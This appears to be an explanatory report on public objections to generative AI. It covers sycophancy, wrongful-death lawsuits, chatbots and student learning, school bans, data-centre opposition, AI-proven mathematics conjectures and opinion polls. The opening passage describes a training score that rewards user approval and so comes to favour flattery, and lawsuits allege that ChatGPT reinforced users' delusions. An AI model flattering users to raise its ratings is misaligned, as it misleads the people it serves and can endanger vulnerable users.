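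If approval makes up 60 per cent of the score, the encouraging answer gets 0.70 and the frank one 0.62, so training now favours flattery, although nobody at the company asked for it.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launching a new version of its model. The model did well on other tests, and the few users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable test results and user feedback and released it. OpenAI later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

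People can like a chatbot that is bad for them, so user ratings are a poor answer to the complaint about dependence. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. By 2025, people were relying heavily on chatbots that seem human, a risk DeepMind's 2021 report had anticipated.

### Lawsuits over harm to vulnerable users

Adam Raine, 16, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT was a defective product without adequate warnings and that the company was negligent. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement before safety. OpenAI replied that Raine had misused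 ChatGPT, had a history of mental health problems and had ignored several suggestions to seek help, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. OpenAI's admission helps his parents only indirectly, by showing that the company was not testing for sycophancy before launches at the time.

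More suits followed. One from December 2025 was the first to link a chatbot to a killing as well as a suicide. It accuses Microsoft of approving a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short, Fortune (2025) reports. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a wrongful-death suit over two deaths go ahead because similar cases in state court would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling was procedural and did not address who is right. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still finding out whether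 the law can hold a developer responsible at all.

Governments also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and the attorneys general of eight more American states on 14 October. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had added parental controls and other protections for teenagers, and that no system could be perfect. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight suits and noted that the states share the same lawyers, so the suits are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be.

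OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic model despite some testers' doubts. The claims that ChatGPT caused deaths, and that the company knowingly accepted the danger for the sake of engagement, are allegations. The number of lawsuits can't settle them, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have killed themselves even if it did no harm, and deaths that a chatbot helped to prevent don't lead to lawsuits. In a single case, the record of what the chatbot wrote is much better evidence, but a jury that reads it still has to judge what the person would have done otherwise.

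It is also unclear what a chatbot should do when someone is in danger. The Raines object that ChatGPT kept talking, but for a person who has told nobody else, ending the conversation abruptly could make things worse. Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review of research, reports that AI tools built to support well-being had some benefits for university students' resilience and sense of connection, but none on measures of depression, anxiety or stress. OpenAI built ChatGPT for general use, not specifically to support well-being.

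### What students learn when a chatbot helps

Teachers first worried that pupils would use ChatGPT to cheat. The more serious complaint is that a pupil who gets help from a chatbot may learn less, even if the help is allowed and every answer is right.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment ran in about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). In each session, students first practised maths that their class had already covered, using their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints without giving the answer.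 The rest had no AI. All of them then sat an exam without any help.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than those without AI. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those without AI. Many students with GPT Base had asked for solutions and copied them, and they did not notice that they were learning less.

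The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the result can't be due to weaker students choosing the chatbot. The study is strong evidence that a chatbot can harm learning if it hands over answers. It provides less evidence about lasting effects, because students took the exam straight after the practice, and it covers only one subject at one school. The result for GPT Tutor deserves as much attention as the harm, because the tutor would have looked very successful from practice scores alone, yet students learned no more from it than from their textbooks. Bastani and colleagues had called an earlier draft *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, but the later title, which mentions guardrails, describes their findings better.

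A much smaller study got far more alarming headlines. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays. The participants were aged 18 to 39 and came from the Boston area (Chow, 2025). A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed weaker connections in some frequency bands, which the researchers took as a sign of "cognitive debt".

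The study can't support that phrase. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study involved up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, of which about 50 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, and the paper doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for this. It also reports one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places. Weaker connections needn't mean less thought, since they can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

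The finding about quotations is easier to believe but not very surprising, since people remember sentences better if they wrote them. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the people who had no help, which counts against the idea that any outside tool weakens the mind. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists warned against reading too much into the experiment.

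Walker, Fesler and colleagues report that the Stanford review had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June 2026, but that only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the others lacked a sound comparison between similar people with and without AI. The 52 studies suggest that students are more likely to learn when they ask a chatbot to explain something than when they have it do the work, though neither use helps consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse in a surprise test on the subject. In others, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study an unfamiliar topic later did better in tests taken without AI.

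*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which FutureEd describes as a working paper from June 2026, compares two kinds of practice problem on an American maths platform. Students could paste text problems into ChatGPT, but problems that relied on graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests, where it was harder to use a chatbot. This is what one would expect if students had been skipping the practice. The study covers ordinary behaviour over a long period, which a laboratory experiment can't do, but it doesn't record who used ChatGPT. Researchers won't be able to repeat the comparison with newer students, because chatbots can now read graphs.

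The dozens of research summaries that report large benefits from AI in schools are less reliable than they look. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of papers that pool the results of many studies. All 39 favoured AI, and the auditors found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed. Pooling doesn't remove a bias that the original studies share. If most of them tested students who still had the chatbot, as in Bastani and colleagues' practice sessions, the average will show a large gain whether or not the students learned anything.

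### The school restrictions of September 2026

Los Angeles and New York, the two largest school districts in the United States, blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but the blocks did not last. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

On 2 September 2026 the New York and Los Angeles school districts both reversed course on AI. New York banned AI tools for pupils up to the eighth grade, when they are about 13 or 14, and limited high school students to an approved list. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the district's pupils (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on school devices for a year.

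Organised parents and teachers did much to bring this about. In March, New York had proposed to leave most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the protests were so intense that the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark". The campaigners had asked for a complete halt and still want tighter rules for teenagers. The complaint had also become an election issue in Chicago, where school board candidates were signing a pledge to halt generative AI in schools for three years.

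Many teachers share the parents' concern. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55 per cent of teachers said that students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57 per cent said that it made it harder to tell what students knew. More than half had received no guidance from their school. A poll can't show whether students learned less, but teachers are well placed to notice when it becomes harder to tell what students know.

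The case for classroom use is strongest for particular pupils and tasks. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Walker that technology can help teachers adapt lessons for children with special needs or those still learning English. The Stanford review found that teachers who started from AI drafts gave more and better feedback without spending more time on it, and that students who got feedback from AI sometimes did as well as those who got it from a teacher. A complete ban on pupils' use would still let teachers adapt lessons with AI, but it could rule out a reading aid that a child needs.

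Neither supporters nor opponents of the bans have much direct evidence about young children. Most studies in the Stanford review took place at universities, and only five experiments on students took place in American schools. Experiments on undergraduates can't show how a chatbot affects a child who is learning to read. A one-year pause is therefore reasonable, especially since a district that had bought software for every classroom would find it hard to stop using it. But a pause is useful only if somebody studies the effects on young children in the meantime.

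The bans may also miss much of the harm, because students can copy answers at home, where a rule about school devices doesn't apply. Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* calls it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to switch generative AI off across a whole school district. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a student searches the web on a school laptop. Even without a ban, teachers can make sure that students practise by having them work on paper in class.

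### One question and one data centre

A single question to a chatbot uses little electricity. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in a second. Fifty such prompts a day would use 12 watt-hours, while an average American home uses nearly 30,000. Google's figure excludes the energy for training the model, and generating a video or running an agent on a long task can use far more. Even so, someone worried about the climate would achieve more by turning down the heating than by giving up a chatbot.

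A large data centre can put a real strain on a town even if each prompt it processes is harmless. A site that draws 50 megawatts around the clock uses 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough for about 40,000 American homes or five billion of Google's median prompts.

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, it projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, slightly more than the roughly 945 it projected in April 2025. The 2025 total was less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and some of that went to video streaming, online shops and other services that existed long before ChatGPT. But companies build data centres in clusters, near cheap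 power and fast connections. According to Fortune (2026), data centres account for about 4.4 per cent of electricity use in the United States, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018, and could reach 12 per cent by 2028.

Fortune also reports that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 and roughly what 600,000 Americans use at home. By 2030, demand from AI could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million people. That would be at least a tenfold increase in seven years, so the forecast probably also counts water used by the power stations that supply the data centres. National totals are of limited use to residents, because a site that evaporates water for cooling may matter far more in a dry region than in a wet one.

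The effect on electricity bills can go either way. Suppose a power company spends $100 million a year on its lines and sells 4 million megawatt-hours, so that each one has to bring in $25 to pay for the lines. A data centre then buys another million. If the existing lines can carry it, the charge falls to $20 for everyone:

$100 million ÷ 5 million = $20

If the company has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines and spreads the cost evenly, the charge rises to $30:

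$150 million ÷ 5 million = $30

A regulator can avoid the increase by making the data centre pay for the lines it needs, and some technology companies have promised to limit the effect on other customers. Residents still face a risk if the lines are built and the data centre never opens. For some residents, the supply itself is uncertain. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that people around Lake Tahoe, in California and Nevada, don't know who will supply their electricity after May 2027, because their current supplier has decided to concentrate on data centres.

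### Opposition to data centres

In March 2026 the polling company Gallup asked Americans for the first time about building a data centre for AI in their area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of respondents were opposed, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power station nearby, and that figure has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

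In April Gallup asked a separate group to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the rest had concerns about AI itself. So the 71 per cent should not count as a measure of how many people object to generative AI. Many opponents might object to a large warehouse or factory for much the same reasons, though Gallup did not ask about either. More accurate chatbots would not resolve their complaints.

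Opposition seems to have hardened since then. In August a poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, a firm that tracks such disputes, found 75 per cent against a data centre near their community, according to TechRadar. Just 4 per cent strongly supported one, down from 13 per cent a year earlier. The change from 71 to 75 per cent means little, because the two polls sampled different groups, but both figures for strong support come from the same company's polling. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that Heatmap Pro also recorded more cancelled projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, amid local resistance. Developers also cancel projects because they can't get power or money, so local resistance may not explain all of the cancellations. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley nevertheless described public pushback as "a binding constraint" on building.

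In Gallup's poll, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed building data centres, with 56 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans strongly opposed. By contrast, seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general. Politicians of both parties can therefore expect some political benefit from challenging AI companies, though they tend to choose different grievances.

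In New York, opposition to data centres reached the state government. On 4 June 2026 the legislature voted to halt certain permits for large data centres for one year, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued a separate order, which became the first statewide pause in the country. It suspends state environmental permits for a year for new sites that can use 50 megawatts or more. *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) reports that she wanted time to write rules that would protect the environment and people's bills.

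Two-thirds of the people who supported building data centres in Gallup's April survey mentioned economic benefits, and 55 per cent mentioned jobs. Jobs are a weaker argument than tax revenue, because a data centre needs many builders for a year or two but few staff once it opens. Tax revenue, which 13 per cent mentioned, can be worth a great deal to a small town, unless the town has waived the taxes to attract the company. President Trump has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar.

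A local poll can't measure how a data centre affects the rest of the country. If AI helps doctors or engineers nationwide, everyone gains a little, while one place gets the noise and the power lines. Every town may then have good reason to refuse, and the country could end up with less computing power than most people would want. That is a reason to compensate the neighbours properly, for instance with lower bills, rather than to overrule them. This argument will only persuade people who think AI is beneficial, and the students who booed praise of AI at their graduations in May would not accept that premise.

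New York has hardly any data centres, Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, so it gave up little by acting first. By May, however, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters, about a third of the state's record peak demand. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so many of those sites would never have opened. During the pause, some of the others may go to a state with weaker rules, which would spare New Yorkers the higher bills but would not help the climate.

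## 2026: objections in mathematics when the answers are correct

In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Software checked many of the proofs line by line, so nobody could reasonably object that those were wrong. Thousands of mathematicians signed protests anyway, mainly about credit and whether people would still understand the subject.

### What AI proved

On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems whose best answer takes too long to find, so programmers settle for a good one. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite sides. A known method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check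 quickly. The conjecture also implies similar limits for many other problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof contained a completely new construction.

In late November Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another conjecture within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Leslie Valiant had proposed it in 1979. It involves two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, they are:

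determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 20 rows, each calculation adds or subtracts about 2.4 quintillion products. Computers can still find the determinant quickly, because its minus signs allow shortcuts. The two companies proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the work needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Many experts regard this as a step towards solving P versus NP, a more famous open problem.

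In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous problems solved each year. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI. Wikipedia's editors decide which problems are famous enough to list, but their choices can hardly explain such a large increase.

### What a checked proof establishes

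Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. A mathematician or an AI model states a theorem in Lean, with every term exactly defined, and then gives a proof in small steps. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from something Lean has already checked. If a model invents a result, as chatbots have invented court cases, Lean rejects the step that relies on it.

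A proof checked in Lean establishes that the theorem, as written, follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. Suppose a programmer writes "at most 2" instead. Every prime differs from itself by 0, so each prime would count as a pair with itself, and Lean would accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as a proof of the conjecture. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warned about this kind of mistranslation in June. The risk is usually manageable, because a mathematician has to read only the statement and its definitions, not the whole proof.

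Lean can't show that anyone understands a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is 17 million lines long in Lean, and Pagel reports that no human has read them. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the result, estimated that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages. Reading that at 20 pages a day would take more than 34 years.

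Almost nobody had thought the hypothesis was false, since computers had already confirmed it for 12 trillion cases. The proof is useful even if nobody reads it, because it secures a century of results that assumed the hypothesis was true. But much of the value people had hoped for was in new ideas. Pagel thinks the 17 million lines almost certainly contain unknown connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

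Accuracy is still a problem in everyday research. Much AI mathematics comes without a Lean proof. OpenAI released hundreds of results in 2026, and Pagel puts the share with Lean proofs at just under half. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, uses language models heavily and sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. Yet in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes having two or three other models look for faults in each promising argument, then reading it critically himself.

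### The Fields Medal winners' declaration

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Two days later Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, spoke to about 150 students and academics at the University of California, Berkeley. He told them that the profession they were graduating into "might not even exist". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the audience reacted angrily and asked so many questions that he couldn't get through a single slide uninterrupted.

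The next day, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now thought the situation had become much worse. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

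The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that wants only the solution can skip all of this. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

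They also point out that supervisors often choose problems to develop students' skills. Tim Gowers, a medallist who did not sign, gives a good example of how this works in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). When he was about 11, he tried to prove a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a third. He looked at the gaps between neighbouring cubes, and then at the gaps between the gaps:

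cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125

gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61

gaps between those: 12, 18, 24

gaps between those: 6, 6

Gowers never found a proof, but he noticed that if you start from squares, cubes or any higher power and keep taking the gaps between successive numbers, you always end with a constant. When he later studied the subject at school, he understood it much better for having discovered this himself. He didn't know that Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a problem can still teach someone a great deal after it has been solved. This is less comforting for research students, whose careers have depended on being the first to solve something.

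Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but he doesn't agree that understanding is its primary goal. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He thinks it has been good to have both, and he doesn't want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. (OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him.)

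Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign either, most enjoys solving hard problems before anyone else. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he also worries about the future of the field. Someone like him may lose more to AI than a colleague who mainly wants to understand, because the colleague can at least study the machine's proof. The declaration overlooks this loss when it treats solving problems as just a means.

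Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomes the machine proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. The classification is a fair precedent for trusting a proof that nobody knows in full. But people wrote the parts of that proof and could explain them to others, while most of the Riemann proof has no human author who could explain it.

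M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he blames mathematicians for rewarding something else, since departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This criticism is largely right, and universities can act on it, whereas asking AI companies to share mathematicians' values probably won't achieve much.

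András Juhász of Oxford, who admits he fears for his own job, thinks many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he wants to expand public mathematical knowledge whether people or machines make the discoveries. He also wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, which brings him closer to the medallists. Unlike them, he refuses to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

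One proof from November meets both sides' standards. The start-up Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model, and on the third day the system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had read and understood it. In September he had written that he never again expected to be needed to prove a theorem. Although he wasn't needed to prove this one, he and his colleagues could still learn from the proof why it was true.

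AI proofs can therefore add to human understanding, as the medallists expected. How much they add depends partly on their length and on whether anyone takes the time to explain them. Models may also get better at explaining their own proofs, which would weaken the objection about understanding but would not address Tsimerman's wish to be first.

### Who signs the proof

The Leiden Declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write it, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, whose website lists 2,616 signatories. According to *mathematics is not rational really*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, it had become something of a consensus by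 the time mathematicians held their international congress in the summer of 2026.

The Leiden Declaration (Alper and colleagues) lists plausible but unreliable arguments as the first threat from AI. Three months later, the Fields medallists did not mention errors. But the declaration also contains the complaints about credit and lost understanding, so mathematicians were making them before the Navier–Stokes result.

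Under the Leiden Declaration, only people should receive credit for a result, and they should take full responsibility for its correctness. Authors should disclose the tools they used and try to find the earlier work that a model drew on. AI companies don't follow the rule on authorship. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*).

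Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system can be an author if it generates a valid proof. *Quick clarification on authorship*, also on Silicon Reckoner, replies that the Leiden rule is a political statement, not one deduced from the idea of an author. This seems right. Copyright law doesn't settle who deserves credit for a theorem either, so mathematicians can choose whichever convention works best for them.

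Each of these conventions has a drawback. Claude can't lose its reputation over a mistake or feel obliged to correct one ten years later. A company can be held responsible, but naming it doesn't show which people chose the problem and guided the work. If only people can sign, someone who typed a few instructions may get credit for a proof they couldn't have found. Alper and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring disclosure. An accurate account of who did what would settle most of the practical questions, whichever name came first.

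On 26 October OpenAI released a proof, checked with the software Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined the proof. Their November paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted it but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Lean could not have caught this because it checks only whether each step follows.

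Even careful citation may not preserve credit for long. *The Leiden Declaration*, a blog post by a critic, notes that mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly, but not the older results behind them. If a machine's proof uses a 2020 theorem, and a hundred later machine proofs use that proof, only the first proof has to cite the theorem. People's work has always eventually stopped being cited in this way, but what used to take decades could take only a few years if AI proofs soon outnumber human ones.

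Alper and colleagues also object to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, on a commercial timetable. During the Thanksgiving weekend in November, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. The algorithm the company announced on Monday was far less alarming, because it would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and it attacks a form of encryption that is not widely used. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the company had acted irresponsibly in letting the rumours spread.

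Disclosure has become much more common. The share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution. By late November, Quanta Magazine put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half. These figures can't show exactly how fast use grew, because the Leiden Declaration asked authors in June to disclose it, and some who were already using AI may have only then begun to say so.

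William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require authors to disclose in detail how they used AI. His essay *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) begins with his own disclosure. He used a model to find examples and legal precedents, help with the bibliography and remind him of words he had forgotten, but he wrote all the text himself. Readers learn far more from this than from a statement that only says the author used AI.

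### Conferences and hiring committees

Disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers that somebody has to check. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had previously drawn about 800 submissions, but in November 2026 the public list for its 2027 meeting showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers must write nearly 5,000 instead of about 2,400. The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers are poor, since AI also helps people write good ones. But even a correct paper takes up a reviewer's time, and the main complaint about slop is also that it takes up people's time.

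In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the conference's programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Every paper needs a video of one of its authors explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

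These rules give authors more reason to avoid careless submissions, because explaining a proof on camera takes some time and an author will be embarrassed in public if the paper turns out to be worthless. The video is a weak test of understanding, though, because an author can read out an explanation that a chatbot wrote. A reviewer would learn more by asking questions, but doing that for 1,665 papers would take a great deal of time.

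Hiring committees see fewer people and can question them at length. A group of theory faculty has urged them to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the proposal in *How Will We Judge?* in November. The proposal partly answers Doğan's criticism, because a candidate would gain nothing from a fourth recent paper and would need to be able to explain the other three.

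The proposal could favour older candidates, who can still present everything they published before July 2026, while a new student can present only three works. Committees can limit that unfairness by comparing people at the same stage of their careers. Deciding what to ask candidates is harder. A candidate who understands a machine's proof thoroughly has shown one valuable skill, but perhaps not the ability to choose a good problem or have a new idea. Committees used to infer those abilities from the proof itself.

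## What surveys and text studies show about the shift

Illustrators, screenwriters and mathematicians have put their objections into lawsuits, contracts and declarations. Most other people who dislike generative AI record their reasons only when a pollster asks or when they post online. These surveys and posts support only part of the usual account, in which complaints about authorship, labour and quality overtook earlier complaints about accuracy. Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023, but few of those who explained their worries to pollsters in 2021 and 2025 mentioned its mistakes.

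### A jump in 2023 and a flat line since

The polling organisation Pew has asked US adults six times since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results by age. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

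| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Almost all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and early August 2023. TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* quotes a Pew researcher calling it "a notable shift in public opinion". The August survey covered 11,201 people, so chance can't explain a 14-point change.

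Pew ran the December survey two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In the following months, Google's chatbot made its mistake about the telescope and a judge fined two lawyers over invented cases. But the pause letter, the statement about extinction and the start of both Hollywood strikes came in the same months, so the timing can't show that false answers caused the jump.

The national figure for concern has hardly moved since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the margin of error of the latest survey at 1.8 points, so the rise from 50 to 52 per cent may be chance. Concern changed much more within some age groups. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasise the rise among younger people, but without the fall in the older group the national figure would have gone up.

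Concern about AI has also risen more among Democrats than among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that these shares had reached 50 and 51 per cent by 2025.

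The question measures which feeling is stronger, so it counts someone who is slightly uneasy the same as someone who expects a catastrophe. The results could stay flat even as people's worry intensifies. The question also doesn't show what people are worried about.

### The reasons people gave in 2021 and 2025

Pew has twice asked worried Americans to explain their concerns about AI in their own words, then sorted the answers into themes. In 2021 it asked the 37 per cent who were more concerned than excited what concerned them most. In 2025 it asked roughly half of the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks for society as high or very high to give their main reason.

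Since the two groups differ in size, their percentages aren't directly comparable. Job loss came up in 19 per cent of the first group's answers. In the second group it was 9 per cent, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2025). Multiplying each figure by the size of the group gives a share of all adults:

2021: 0.37 × 0.19 = 0.07, or 7 per cent

2025: 0.57 × 0.09 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

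The table does the same for the other themes that roughly match.

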